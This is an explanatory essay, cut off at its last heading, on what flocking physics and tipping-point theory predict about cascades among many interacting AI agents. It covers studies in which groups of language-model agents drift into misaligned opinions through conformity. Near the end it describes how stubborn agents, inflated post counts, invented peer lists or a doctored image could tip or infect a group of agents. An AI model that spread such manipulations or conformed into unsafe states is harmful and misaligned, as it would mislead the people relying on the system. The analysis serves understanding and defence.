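# What collective motion science predicts about cascades among many interacting AI agents

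## What a cascade is and how group behaviour is modelled

Collective motion is the coordinated movement of a group that has no leader and no shared plan. Examples include starlings above a roost, schools of fish and colonies of bacteria. Each individual adjusts to a few others near it, and these small adjustments together produce the pattern of the whole group. Since the 1980s researchers have simulated such groups on computers and filmed real ones, and physicists have provided terms for describing how a group holds together and how it suddenly changes.

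A cascade is a change that spreads because one individual's behaviour alters the behaviour of others. In the 1980s, Potts studied high-speed footage of flying sandpipers frame by frame and concluded that any bird could start a manoeuvre, which then spread outward through the flock like a wave. Sun, Wang and colleagues describe this as an early study of how flock movement begins in *Networked Collective Dynamics in Animal Ecology and Cell Biology*.

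A newer question is whether this science can help predict cascades among language agents. These are AI systems that run on a large language model and take actions or send messages with little human direction. Many of them may work at once, reading and acting on each other's output, and the worry is that a large number will go wrong together.

*Machine behaviour* (2019), a review article in *Nature* by Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, already compared groups of machines with groups of animals. It proposed studying algorithms the way biologists study animals, by watching what they do in their surroundings. Its passage on groups of machines discusses flocking birds, schooling fish and financial markets, where trading programs respond to each other faster than any person can. It describes flash crashes, very fast falls in market prices that largely reverse within minutes, as clearly unintended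 consequences of algorithms, and asks: "Might algorithms interact to create a larger market crisis?" It also warns against relying on animal groups for the answer, because most research on animal groups and robot swarms had dealt with simple units, while many animals and a growing number of AI agents are sophisticated, and machines can communicate instantly across the globe.

Iain Couzin, an animal-behaviour researcher and one of its authors, also co-wrote *Stewardship of global collective behavior* (2021) with Joseph Bak-Coleman and others. That paper was mainly about people on social media. It called for the study of collective behaviour to become a "crisis discipline" like medicine or climate science, according to the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre where two of the co-authors worked. The paper argued that complex systems under stress tend to show "finite resilience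 followed by catastrophic, sudden, and often irreversible changes".

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a long report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues from the Cooperative AI Foundation, states the worry about advanced AI most fully. Software agents are easy to copy, so networks of them can grow larger than networks of people. They also act faster than people, and because they are general-purpose, they may connect to one another more densely. The report acknowledges, however, that research on unstable group dynamics had so far mostly covered small, abstract games played by simple learning programs. *Human-machine social systems* (2024) argues that even "dumb" artificial agents can produce unintended outcomes once they are numerous and depend on one another, and gives the hypothetical example of a flash crash in a city full of self-driving cars.

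### Cascade or common cause

Suppose a company runs a hundred agents, and each fails in one hour out of every hundred. If the failures are independent, ten or more agents will fail in the same hour less than once in ten million hours. A company that sees this happen twice in a year can be sure that the failures are linked. Failures are correlated when many agents fail at the same time more often than they would if they failed independently. This can happen in two different ways.

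In a cascade, a problem spreads from agent to agent. Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on a very simple chain. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles, and GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, each time working from the previous version. At the start, GPT-3.5 could answer about 96% of the questions from the text. By the eighth rewrite, it could answer fewer than 60%. Both models are now old, and a chain of rewrites is very different from a flock, but the mechanism is clear. Each rewrite inherited errors from the one before and added some of its own.

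Agents that have no contact with each other can still fail together from a common cause, such as a shared model, input or task. If a thousand agents run on one model that misreads a certain kind of invoice, all of them will misread it, even if they have never exchanged a message. Monoculture means that many users rely on the same model, or on models that make similar errors. Hammond and colleagues expect it to be widespread, because few organisations can afford to train the most capable models and the training data of those models overlap heavily.

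Counting failures will not distinguish a cascade from failures with a common cause, but an experiment can. Cutting the links between the agents stops a cascade but not failures with a common cause. Giving half the agents a different model tends to reduce common-cause failures, while a cascade usually continues, although it may also slow down if the new model is less easily influenced. The remedies therefore differ, and a company that buys models from three suppliers for safety may have done very little about errors that spread through messages.

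Real events can combine a common cause with a cascade. In discussing the 2010 flash crash in US shares, Hammond and colleagues note that trading programs with similar strategies may all sell at once because they read the same signal. That signal is the common cause of the sales, but the sales also push the price down, and a cascade begins when other programs react to the price.

The distinction matters for applying animal research to AI agents, because models of flocks describe what happens when individuals respond to each other. They explain little about a thousand agents that make the same mistake separately. If most correlated failures among language agents turn out to have common causes, the physics of flocks will be largely irrelevant to them.

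### Simulated birds

The best-known early model came from computer animation. Craig Reynolds, a programmer at the computer company Symbolics, wanted to show a flock on screen without scripting the path of every bird. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules, in decreasing order of priority:

1. avoid collisions with nearby flockmates;
2. try to match their speed and heading;
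3. try to stay close to them.

These are local interaction rules, meaning that each individual adjusts to a few others near it. No boid tracks the whole flock, and no central program steers the boids.

Reynolds argued that real flocks should work in a similar way. Herring on their way to spawn swim in schools as long as 17 miles, with millions of fish, and flocks never seem to become full as new birds join. If each animal had to keep track of all the others, the effort would grow with the group, and the system would break down at some size. Nobody has observed such a limit, so the work each animal does must be roughly the same in a small group as in a huge one. Reynolds acknowledged that the simulation's success was hard to measure objectively. The simulation agreed with some statistics from zoologists, and people who watched it recognised a flock.

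Physicists wanted something simpler that they could measure. In 1995 Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, dropped collision avoidance and the pull toward the group, and kept only alignment. Their particles are points that move at constant speed on a flat square, where anything that leaves by one edge comes back in at the opposite one. At each time step every particle takes the average direction of all particles within a fixed distance of it, itself included, and adds a random error:

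θ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ + Δθ

Here θ is the particle's heading, the angle brackets stand for the average over its neighbourhood, and Δθ is a random angle between −η/2 and +η/2, where η is the noise. When η is small, particles copy their neighbours accurately, but at η = 2π the copying has no effect because Δθ can turn a particle in any direction.

Order appears in the group when noise falls or when density, the number of particles per unit of area, rises. Vicsek and colleagues published pictures of 300 particles that show this. In a large square, with errors of at most about 3 degrees either way, the particles formed separate clusters, each travelling in its own direction. In a square a fifth as wide, with the same limit on errors, all the particles moved the same way. No direction is built into the rule, so the shared direction arose by chance from the starting positions and the random errors. When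 errors could reach about 57 degrees either way, in a square slightly wider than the small one, the particles wandered more or less at random.

*The Physics of the Vicsek Model* (2015) offers a simple explanation for the threshold. A group can share a direction only if information about that direction can travel across the entire group. Noise distorts this information, and individuals with few neighbours nearby pass it on too rarely.

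### Order, correlation and sensitivity

The Vicsek model is small enough to define most of the terms that later arguments depend on.

An order parameter is one number that says how far a group acts alike. Vicsek and colleagues added up the velocities of all N particles as arrows, took the length of the total, and divided it by what the length would be if every arrow pointed the same way:

vₐ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (N·v)

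vₐ is close to 0 when the headings are random, because the arrows cancel, and equals 1 when all the headings are the same. For language agents that choose between two answers, the corresponding number would be the net opinion, which is the share that picks one answer minus the share that picks the other.

An order parameter describes agreement, but not who is influencing whom. For that, physicists look at the disagreements. Take each bird's velocity and subtract the average velocity of the flock. What remains is a small deviation, u, which shows whether this bird is drifting left, say, or flying a little faster than the rest. Then take all pairs of birds a distance r apart and average the product of their deviations:

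C(r) = ⟨uᵢ · uⱼ⟩

If neighbours deviate in the same way, C is positive at short distances. It falls as r grows and must drop below zero somewhere, because deviations from an average add up to zero over the whole group. The correlation length is the distance over which deviations remain related. *Scale-free correlations in bird flocks* (2009), a study of starlings, took it to be the distance at which C reaches zero. In most physical materials, the conditions determine this length, and it stays the same however large the sample is. If it instead grows in proportion to the size of the group, the correlation is scale-free, and deviations on one side of the group are related to deviations far away, however large the group is. *Correlation functions as a tool to study collective behaviour phenomena in biological systems* (Grigera, 2021) is a practical guide to these calculations for researchers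 outside physics. It covers the effects of limited size in particular detail, because most groups that biologists can measure are small by a physicist's standards.

Susceptibility is how much the whole group changes in response to a small push. In the Vicsek model, the push could be a faint breeze that turns every particle very slightly toward north. At high noise, random errors overwhelm the breeze and the group stays disordered. At very low noise, the particles already move in almost the same direction, so the breeze can hardly increase their alignment. In between, around the noise level at which order first appears, a weak push can raise the order parameter a great deal.

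Physicists often can't push a flock and measure its response, so they commonly estimate its sensitivity from how much the order parameter fluctuates on its own, computing N times its variance. For a system in thermal equilibrium, the two methods give the same answer up to a constant. A flock is not in equilibrium, because its members keep spending energy to move, so estimating its sensitivity this way relies on the common assumption that the two methods still agree.

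The boundary between disorder and order, where susceptibility is greatest, is the critical point. Near it Vicsek and colleagues had trouble with their own simulations. With 4,000 and 10,000 particles, runs from different starting positions gave results that varied by around 5%, which they put down to slow settling and large fluctuations. Both are typical of critical points. They also found that order grew from zero without a jump, roughly as

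vₐ ∝ (η_c − η)^0.45

where η_c is the noise at the critical point. The exponent makes the rise steep: going a hundred times closer to the threshold reduces the order parameter only about eightfold. On the low-noise side lies the ordered regime, the conditions in which mutual influence is strong enough to hold a group to a common state.

### The branching ratio

Another way to describe a cascade ignores space and direction and just counts events. An event might be a bird's turn, a sale of shares or an agent's mistaken message. The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. If n is 0.5, a hundred mistakes trigger fifty more, which trigger twenty-five, and so on. The average total that grows from a single event, counting the event itself, is

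1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

as long as n is below 1. The averages climb slowly and then very fast. The last two columns below assume that the number of events each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for independent random counts.

| Branching ratio n | Average total events | Standard deviation of the total | First events that trigger nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
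| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 1,000 | 37% |

A group with n near 1 is hard to predict, partly because a small error in estimating n changes the forecast a lot. Someone who measures 0.98 when the true value is 0.99 will expect 50 events and get an average of 100. The same error around 0.5 would change the forecast by a few hundredths of an event.

Even a perfect estimate of n would not help much in predicting the size of the next cascade. At n = 0.99, slightly more than half of all cascades end after one or two events. The average is 100 events only because a few cascades contain thousands, and nothing about the first event shows how large its cascade will be. An engineer could look at several dozen incidents in such a system, find nearly all of them trivial, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

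The formula breaks down at n = 1, which is the critical point of this process. Below 1, cascades die out, but above 1 a cascade has a real chance of growing until it runs out of individuals to affect. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment with n above 1, in which Gu and colleagues (2024) planted one doctored image in a simulated network of up to a million agents. The image made each agent that received it misbehave and pass it on. The number of rounds needed to reach everyone grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If every affected agent affects one more per round, the total doubles each time, and twenty doublings are enough to reach a million agents.

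### Critical points and tipping points

A critical point is different from a tipping point, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A group is most sensitive at a critical point. A tipping point is the level of outside pressure at which one stable state disappears and the group jumps to another.

The idea of a tipping point owes much to ecology. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (2001) drew together studies of lakes, coral reefs, oceans, forests and arid lands in which smooth change in the surroundings had ended in a sudden switch to a contrasting state. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, give the usual mathematical picture, a ball in a landscape of hollows and hills. The position of the ball, x, is the state of the system, and it rolls downhill:

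dx/dt = −dV/dx

where V is the height of the ground. Each hollow is a stable state. As outside conditions change, the hollow that holds the ball gets shallower, until at some threshold it merges with the hilltop beside it and vanishes. The ball then rolls into another hollow. Putting the conditions back to where they were just before the jump restores the old hollow but does not bring back the ball.

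Hastings and colleagues point out that this differs from an ordinary critical transition in physics because several stable states can exist under exactly the same conditions, as with savanna and forest. Fish schools are another example. Sun and colleagues describe a model by Couzin and co-workers in which, with the same settings, a school can either circle around an empty centre or swim in one direction, depending on how well aligned the fish were at the start.

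The same thing could happen to language agents. Suppose a thousand of them choose between suppliers A and B, and each can see what the others have chosen. All of them use A. Evidence then accumulates that B is better, until any agent deciding alone would pick B. If the agents give enough weight to each other's choices, they still stay with A. This state is metastable, meaning that it persists even though the agents' own leanings favour another. More evidence for B changes little for a while, but at the tipping point the group can no longer stay with A, and almost all the agents switch.

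A group of this kind is in the ordered regime, well away from its critical point. Near a critical point, fluctuations are large and small pushes constantly have visible effects. In the ordered regime, the agents agree and most pushes have no effect, so the group can look dependable until shortly before it jumps. The ball starts to wander further and return more slowly only as the hollow becomes very shallow.

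A group can also tip before it reaches the threshold. Hastings and colleagues describe tipping by noise, where a random disturbance pushes a system out of a state that is still stable, and tipping by speed, where conditions change too quickly for the system to adjust. An ecosystem may survive a slow change and collapse under a fast one of the same size. A tipping point calculated for slow change and little noise is therefore an upper limit on the pressure a group could withstand. The ecologists also observe that ecosystems can change so slowly after they tip that quick action may still rescue them, but this is much less likely to be true of software.

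Researchers have long disagreed about whether order in the Vicsek model appears smoothly or with a jump. The model's inventors reported a smooth transition, and hence a critical point. *Onset of collective and cohesive motion* found instead that order appears with a jump, and that the transition had looked smooth only because the simulations used too few particles. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) defended the original result with simulations of slow-moving particles, in which the transition stayed smooth with as many as 131,044 of them. The jump has since gained support. *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) reports that the transition is best understood as something like the change between gas and liquid, including metastable states.

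In that picture, dense bands of aligned particles travel through a thin, disordered background. *Fluctuation-Induced First Order Transition to Collective Motion* (2024) also found these bands in large enough simulated groups of particles that follow a fixed number of nearest neighbours, however far away. Theory still predicted bands when a particle's neighbours were defined as those bordering its own patch of space, but no simulation was big enough to show them. For groups of a few thousand birds or agents, the smooth description may well be more accurate in practice, even if an infinitely large flock would show the jump.

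## The view that large groups can be poised to react as one

Some physicists hold that starling flocks stay close to a critical point, so that a danger only a few birds have seen can change the course of thousands. Most of their evidence comes from Rome, where starlings circle over their roosts on winter evenings before settling. A team of physicists there photographed the flocks from more than one angle at once and worked out each bird's position in three dimensions. Earlier studies of this kind had covered a few tens of animals.

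### About seven neighbours

A starling in a flock can see many more birds than it responds to. *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues, 2007) estimates how many it responds to, using the birds' relative positions in ten flocks of up to 2,600 birds. A starling's nearest neighbour is rarely straight ahead of it or straight behind. This pattern weakens with each more distant neighbour, and after the sixth or seventh the positions look random, as they would if the birds ignored each other. The researchers inferred that a starling responds directly only to its nearest six or seven neighbours.

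Starlings seem to respond to a fixed number of neighbours, however far away they are, rather than to every bird within a certain distance. The estimated number of neighbours each bird responded to stayed at six or seven across flocks that differed greatly in density. Under a distance rule, that number should have been much higher in dense flocks, because a radius that took in ten birds in the densest flock took in only one in the sparsest.

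A simulated predator attack suggested why this might help them. Flocks most often stayed whole when each bird followed a fixed number of neighbours, but most often broke into five pieces when each bird responded to everyone within a fixed distance. Young, Scardovi and colleagues (2013) calculated in *Starling Flock Networks Manage Uncertainty in Consensus at Low Cost* that following six or seven neighbours best balances the group's cohesion against each bird's effort.

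### Correlations that grow with the flock

If each bird follows only seven others, a change of course must pass from bird to bird for a flock of 4,000 to respond as a unit. How far it travels depends on how accurately the birds copy one another. *Scale-free correlations in bird flocks* compares this to the game of telephone, in which each player whispers only to the next, but a phrase can travel far if the players repeat it accurately.

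The study covered 24 flocks of 122 to 4,268 birds, between 9 and 86 metres long. All were highly ordered, with an average polarization, an order parameter based only on the birds' directions, of 0.96 (standard deviation 0.03). But order alone is weak evidence of how a flock will respond. Birds that all follow one leader would also fly in the same direction, yet if a falcon attacked where the leader could not see it, most of the flock would carry on as before.

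The researchers therefore looked at how each bird's velocity differed from the flock's mean. The differences were small, but the flock contained large patches of birds whose velocities all differed from the mean in the same direction. The correlation C(r) between the differences of two birds a distance r apart was close to 1 for neighbors and fell steadily with distance until it became negative. In effect, each flock consisted of two patches that differed from the mean in opposite directions.

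The correlation length, the distance at which C(r) crosses zero, was 0.35 times the length of the flock, or about 3.5 metres in a flock 10 metres long and 28 metres in one 80 metres long. The fit across the 24 flocks had a correlation coefficient of 0.98.

The team also estimated how quickly correlation would fade with distance in a flock so large that its edges no longer mattered. They assumed the form

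C(r) ∝ 1/r^γ

and found γ = 0.19 ± 0.08. With that exponent, a tenfold increase in distance weakens the correlation by only about a third. The estimate is rough, because the correlation lengths barely spanned a factor of ten. A logarithmic decline fitted about equally well, and so did no decline at all. If γ is practically zero, two birds 10 metres apart in a 100-metre flock are as strongly correlated as two birds 1 metre apart in a 10-metre flock.

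C(r) has to cross zero somewhere in any group, so the researchers tested whether their method would make the crossing point grow with the group even when correlations were short. They kept the birds' real positions but replaced their deviations with random arrows, generated so that correlation died away over a chosen length. When that length was a twentieth of the flock, the arrows formed many small patches, and the measured correlation length matched the chosen one instead of growing with the flock. The artificial data resembled the real birds only when the chosen length exceeded the size of the flock. The method would therefore have detected short-range correlations in the real flocks.

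### Why speed is better evidence than direction

Long-range correlations in direction can arise without a critical point. If every bird in a flock turned by the same angle, they would all still be flying parallel, and nothing would pull the flock back to its old course. A turn that varies gently across the flock meets almost as little resistance, so small changes of direction can spread very far in any well-ordered group whose members align with each other. Physicists know this result from magnets as Goldstone's theorem. Schubring and Ohmann (2013), in *Density-Independent Model of Self-Propelled Particles*, found tentative signs of it in a simulated flock, where the correlation length grew roughly with the size of the system even in the ordered phase.

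Speed differs from direction because a starling has a comfortable cruising speed, and speeding up or slowing down takes more effort than turning. If the whole flock flew faster, every bird would feel the strain and tend to slow down again. Deviations in speed should therefore die out over some fixed distance, unless each bird's tendency to return to its cruising speed is very weak compared with its tendency to match its neighbours.

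In the 24 flocks, though, the correlation length for speed was 0.36 times the length of the flock, almost the same as for direction, and the exponent was again 0.19, with an uncertainty of 0.11. The Vicsek model could not have produced this result because it keeps speed constant. The Rome team said they knew too little about how starlings coordinate to be certain, and that very accurate copying might explain part of the pattern without a critical point. They still thought criticality was the likelier explanation, mainly because of the speed result.

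### Predicting the flock from its neighbourhoods

A stronger test would start from what neighbours do and see whether the behaviour of the whole flock follows. Bialek, Cavagna and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical mechanics for natural flocks of birds*, did this with a maximum-entropy model. The method takes a few measured averages and, of all the probability distributions that match them, picks the most random one, so that it builds in as few assumptions as possible. Their only measurement was how closely each bird's direction agreed, on average, with that of its nearest neighbours. The resulting model gives a set of flight directions s₁, s₂, … the probability

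P ∝ exp[(J/2) Σ sᵢ · sⱼ]

where the sum runs over each bird i and its nearest neighbours j, and J is the strength of alignment. This is also the standard equation for a magnet whose atoms tend to line up.

Fitting J and the number of neighbours to the local data left nothing else to adjust. The model then correctly predicted how correlation falls with distance across the entire flock, and also much subtler correlations among groups of four birds. Given only the directions of the birds on the border, it also predicted fairly well which way the birds inside were flying.

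The model fitted best with about 21 neighbours, three times the earlier figure. But when the team tested the method on simulated flocks with a known number of neighbours, it overestimated that number by almost the same factor. Correcting for this gave 7.8, close to what Ballerini and colleagues had found by a quite different method. The model also treats each bird's neighbours as fixed, although real birds change places. *Local equilibrium in bird flocks* (2015) found that starlings align with their neighbours much faster than they swap them, which supports this simplification.

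Bialek, Cavagna and colleagues (2013), in *Social interactions dominate speed control in driving natural flocks toward criticality*, then added speed. They pictured two sets of springs, one tying each bird's velocity to its neighbours' and the other tying its speed to the flock's normal cruising speed. The stiffness of the first is J and that of the second is g. In a very large flock, deviations in speed would stay correlated over a distance of about

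ξ ≈ r √(J·n / g)

where r is the typical distance to a neighbour and n is the number of neighbours. When g reaches zero, ξ becomes infinite, which is the critical point.

The data gave g/(J·n) of about 0.001, so ξ is roughly 32 times the distance between neighbours. Neighbouring starlings fly about a metre apart, so ξ is comparable to the size of the flocks. If each bird controlled its own speed a hundred times more tightly, ξ would shrink to about three metres, and a large flock would consist of many patches that behave almost independently.

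The team set g from how much speeds varied within a flock, not by fitting the long-range correlations, which followed from that value. If the variance had differed by a factor of two, the predicted correlations would have faded much faster than those of real starlings. Bialek and colleagues think this tuning helps the birds, because near the critical point a signal from one bird on the border that notices a threat can reach the entire flock, whereas far from it the signal would affect only a handful of others. This is probably the best quantitative case for near-criticality in any animal group, although other researchers dispute whether long-range correlations show that a flock is near a critical point.

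### How a turn crosses a flock

All these measurements describe flocks at single moments. In *Information transfer and behavioural inertia in starling flocks*, Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues (2014) instead followed 12 turns as they happened, filming at 170 frames a second. They calculated which bird in each pair turned first and how much earlier it turned, then ranked the whole flock in order of turning.

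The first birds to turn were always close together, and the rest followed in order of distance. This ruled out a common cause, such as a gunshot startling all the birds at once, because the delays would then have had no spatial pattern. The turns spread through the flock at 20 to 40 metres a second, while the flocks flew at 7 to 12 metres a second. At that rate a turn can cross a flock of 400 birds in little more than half a second. The last birds turned almost as sharply as the first.

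Standard models of alignment predict something much slower. In them a change of direction spreads like heat through metal, so it takes four times as long to go twice as far, and it fades on the way. Attanasi and colleagues traced the problem to an unrealistic assumption that birds can change direction instantly. Once they gave each bird some inertia, so that it resists a sudden change in how tightly it is turning, their equations produced a wave that keeps its strength. The new theory also predicts that the wave's speed c depends on the polarization Φ:

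c/a ∝ 1/√(1 − Φ)

where a is the average distance between nearest neighbours. By this formula, a rise in polarization from 0.80 to 0.95 doubles the speed, and the 12 flocks followed the predicted relationship reasonably well.

The turns clearly show that a local change can spread through a whole flock, but they are weaker evidence for a critical point. The theory that explains them requires strong order and inertia, and it holds far inside the ordered regime. Groups of agents might therefore pass on a disturbance without weakening it, even if they are not near a critical point.

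Flocks can also turn without a predator to trigger them. In *Emergence of collective changes in travel direction of starling flocks*, Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues (2014) studied turns with no visible cause and found that they began near the tips of the flock's long axis. Birds there have fewer neighbours holding them to the common direction, and they strayed from it more often and for longer than other birds.

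"React as one" is still something of an exaggeration. In *A mechanistic understanding of collective escape in starling flocks*, Papadopoulou, Hildenbrandt and colleagues (2026) filmed flocks fleeing from a robotic predator and found that birds in the same flock often made different evasive manoeuvres, with several collective patterns occurring at the same time.

### What the view would predict for language agents

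The three predictions here are inferences from research on starlings, which did not address language agents. Applying that research to agents requires a substitute for physical distance, and the natural one is the number of links separating two agents, where a link means that one agent reads the other's output.

If a population of agents were near-critical, its correlations should grow with its size. Suppose 10,000 agents each estimate a price. If their errors are independent, the average will typically have an error 1% as large as a single agent's. If they err together in patches of 50, there are 200 independent patches, and the figure rises to about 7%. But if a patch always covers half the population, as it roughly does in a starling flock, the figure is about 70%, and adding more agents does not reduce it. A company that relied on large numbers of agents to cancel out mistakes would then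 get little benefit from them.

A single disturbance should also affect about the same share of a near-critical population, on average, however large the population is. In an ordinary population, one false message might mislead 20 agents whether there are 1,000 or 100,000 in total, so the share misled would fall from 2% to 0.02%. An easy test is to plant the same false message in populations of different sizes and count how many agents change their answers.

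The last prediction is that a cascade doesn't need a leader. It could start with any small cluster of agents, perhaps most easily with those that have few links to the rest, like the starlings at the tips. An orchestrator, which is one agent that instructs all the others, might protect the group from some disturbances because an error that never reached it would not spread, although its own errors would reach everyone.

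### Measurements in AI agents

The prediction about leaders has some support. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Ashery and co-workers in which populations of language-model agents formed shared conventions spontaneously, but it also cites warnings that such agents behave inconsistently in social simulations. Forming a convention without a leader is also easier than passing a sudden change through a group that already agrees, as starlings do.

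Evidence on whether correlations grow with the population is mixed. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports how sensitive groups of small language models were (their susceptibility) when placed on square grids, the largest with about 1,200 agents. The researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Each of the three models had a temperature at which the group was most sensitive, and this peak in sensitivity grew with the grid, much as it would near a critical point. But it grew at a different rate for each model, and at a critical point of the kind being tested for, the rate would not depend on the model. The paper concludes that the groups were not critical in this sense. One model's rate was close to that expected of a magnet, which the paper attributes to coincidence. In another experiment, described in *Indirect tipping*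 (2026), chance variation in individual agents' decisions mattered less as the population grew, the opposite of what would be expected near a critical point.

A single doctored image reached every agent in Gu and colleagues' experiment, but that population had a branching ratio above 1, so it was already past the critical point. Ordinary claims spread less easily. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how likely an agent is to adopt a claim as more of its peers endorse it. The probability followed an S-shaped curve with a threshold, so a lone source usually has little effect, and the claim spreads only once several peers support it. The threshold depended on how plausible the claim was and how reliable its source was. In the starling models, by contrast, each bird responds to the average of its neighbours,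 so even one bird that changes course influences the others somewhat.

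## The view that tipping points of AI agent groups can be calculated

An agent that ignores one dissenting peer may give in when nearly all its peers dissent. If it responds to each level of disagreement in a regular way, researchers can measure that response one reply at a time and then work out what a whole group will do. Several physicists think this is possible using equations taken almost unchanged from the theory of magnets. They expect a group to resist small pushes and then switch almost completely once the push passes a certain size, which an engineer could calculate in advance. They do not expect groups of agents to sit near a critical point.

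*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) makes the most complete case for this view. Giordano De Marzo summarizes the argument in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, saying that groups of individually aligned agents can settle into misaligned states "purely through conformity".

### A rule with two numbers

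The team tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from gun control to cats versus dogs. A group usually had 50 agents, all running the same model, and each agent started with one of the two opinions. At every step the researchers picked one agent at random and showed it a list of the other agents' opinions under random names. They asked only which opinion the agent wanted to support and offered no reward for agreeing. The agent did not see its own previous opinion and had no memory of earlier steps.

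The order parameter is the net opinion, m, which runs from −1 when everyone supports B to +1 when everyone supports A. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent chose A followed the same S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here tanh is a function that rises from −1 to +1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow whichever side is ahead. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they nearly always join the larger side. The bias, h, measures the agents' own leaning and is positive if they favour A. In a group of 50, a bias of 0.1 affects an agent about as much as two or three of its peers switching to A.

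With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent picks A 60% of the time when the others are evenly split. When 45 of 50 support B, it picks A only about 6% of the time, despite its own lean towards A.

Physicists have used this rule since the 1960s to simulate a magnet in which every atom responds to the average of all the others. β corresponds to the inverse of temperature and h to an outside magnetic field. Bialek and colleagues fitted a model from the same family to starlings, but in their model each bird responds only to its nearest neighbours.

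### When a group can hold an opinion its members disfavour

A group comes to rest when the average reply of the next agent matches the net opinion the group already has. The average reply is 2P − 1, so the condition is

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

If β is below 1, only one value of m satisfies this, and the group always ends up there. If β is above 1 and the bias is weak, there are three solutions: two stable states, one on each side, and a divide between them. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, the stable states are m ≈ +0.97 and m ≈ −0.93, and the divide is at m ≈ −0.20. A group of 50 that starts with 35 supporters of B will therefore usually drift towards B, even though every agent has a weak bias towards A.

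As the bias grows, the disfavoured state and the divide move closer together until they merge and vanish, like the hollow and the hilltop in the ecologists' landscape. They merge where the two sides of the equation have the same slope, which gives β(1 − m²) = 1, or |m| = √(1 − 1/β). Putting that back into the resting condition gives the largest bias at which the disfavoured state survives:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

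For β = 2 this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A bias of 0.1 is well below that, so a group can stay on the side opposite its bias for a very long time.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it holds the opposite opinion to the one it would reach if it started evenly split. This definition does not depend on human values, and it applies to opinions about cats and dogs as much as to opinions about vaccines. But the same mathematics would also apply to a group that leans towards a safe action and gets stuck on an unsafe one.

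More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Smaller models tended to have a weaker majority force and fewer pairs in the region. To check the calculated boundary, the team took 20 random pairs for each model and started ten groups per pair with 95% of the agents holding the opinion the model disfavoured. Groups with pairs inside the region tended to keep that opinion, while the others returned to the opinion the model favoured.

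Groups of 50 Gemma agents choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification when they started evenly split. When 35 of the 50 started on biological sex classification, some runs ended on each side, and when 45 did, nearly all runs stayed with it. Groups choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" returned to renewable energy from any starting split.

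### Working out a tipping point

To push a group from one state to the other, the researchers added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. The ordinary agents saw them in the list like any other peer. Let z be the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, and let s be +1 if they support A and −1 if they support B. The net opinion that everyone sees, M, then settles where

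M = tanh[β(M + h)] + z(s − M)

The group tips when its present resting state merges with the divide, and matching the slopes again gives

z_c = β{1 − tanh²[β(M + h)]} − 1

Solving the two equations together for β = 2 and h = 0.1 gives a critical ratio of stubborn B supporters to ordinary agents of z_c ≈ 0.284. With 50 ordinary agents, the threshold is 14.2 stubborn supporters, so the group tips when the fifteenth is added.

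| Stubborn supporters of B | Ordinary agents supporting A, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49 |
| 10 | 47 |
| 14 | 42 |
| 15 | 2 |
| 0, after removing all 15 | 2 |

With ten dissenters, A loses only two supporters, so someone watching the group's opinion might think it very secure. Bringing the group back to A takes far fewer agents because the group itself leans toward A. The calculation gives z_c ≈ 0.109 for the return, or 5.5 agents, so six stubborn supporters of A are enough.

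These figures describe the average course and leave out chance. With 14 dissenters, the group is only three or four switches from the divide, and random replies could easily cause that many. A real group of 50 would therefore often tip a little early. Hastings and colleagues describe the same tipping by noise in ecosystems.

The last row of the table shows hysteresis, meaning that the group's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. Two groups can have identical agents and prompts and still hold opposite opinions because one once contained dissenters. The agents have no memory of the dissenters, but the current list of opinions is enough to keep the group where it is.

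De Marzo and colleagues started with 30 stubborn agents on one side of a group of 50, gradually replaced them with 30 on the other side, and then reversed the process. The group switched at different points in the two directions. Across models and opinion pairs, the observed tipping points varied around the calculated ones, but their averages closely matched the theory. In another test, 35 stubborn agents moved a Gemma group to "biological sex classification", and the group stayed there after they left. Even 225 stubborn opponents of renewable energy could move a group only while they were present.

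For some pairs, stubborn agents could tip the group even when they made up less than 10% of it. An attacker might need fewer still, because agents respond to the opinions they see, not to how many agents hold them. If agents count posts, three dissenters who post five times as often as everyone else look like 15. An attacker could also show a single agent an invented list of peers, without any real group.

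The match between theory and observation is less surprising than it looks, because each agent saw a shuffled list under fresh random names, so little besides the wording and the count could affect its reply. Apart from P(m), which the researchers had measured, only chance could shape the group's behaviour. The comparison does confirm that two numbers describe the replies well enough and that 50 agents are enough for the averages to work. Bialek and colleagues' predictions for flocks could have failed in many more ways, because nobody controlled what the birds saw.

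A company whose system works like this one could still measure β and h for its own prompt from separate replies, without running the whole group. It could then use those values to calculate how many compromised agents the group would withstand.

### Agents that give reasons

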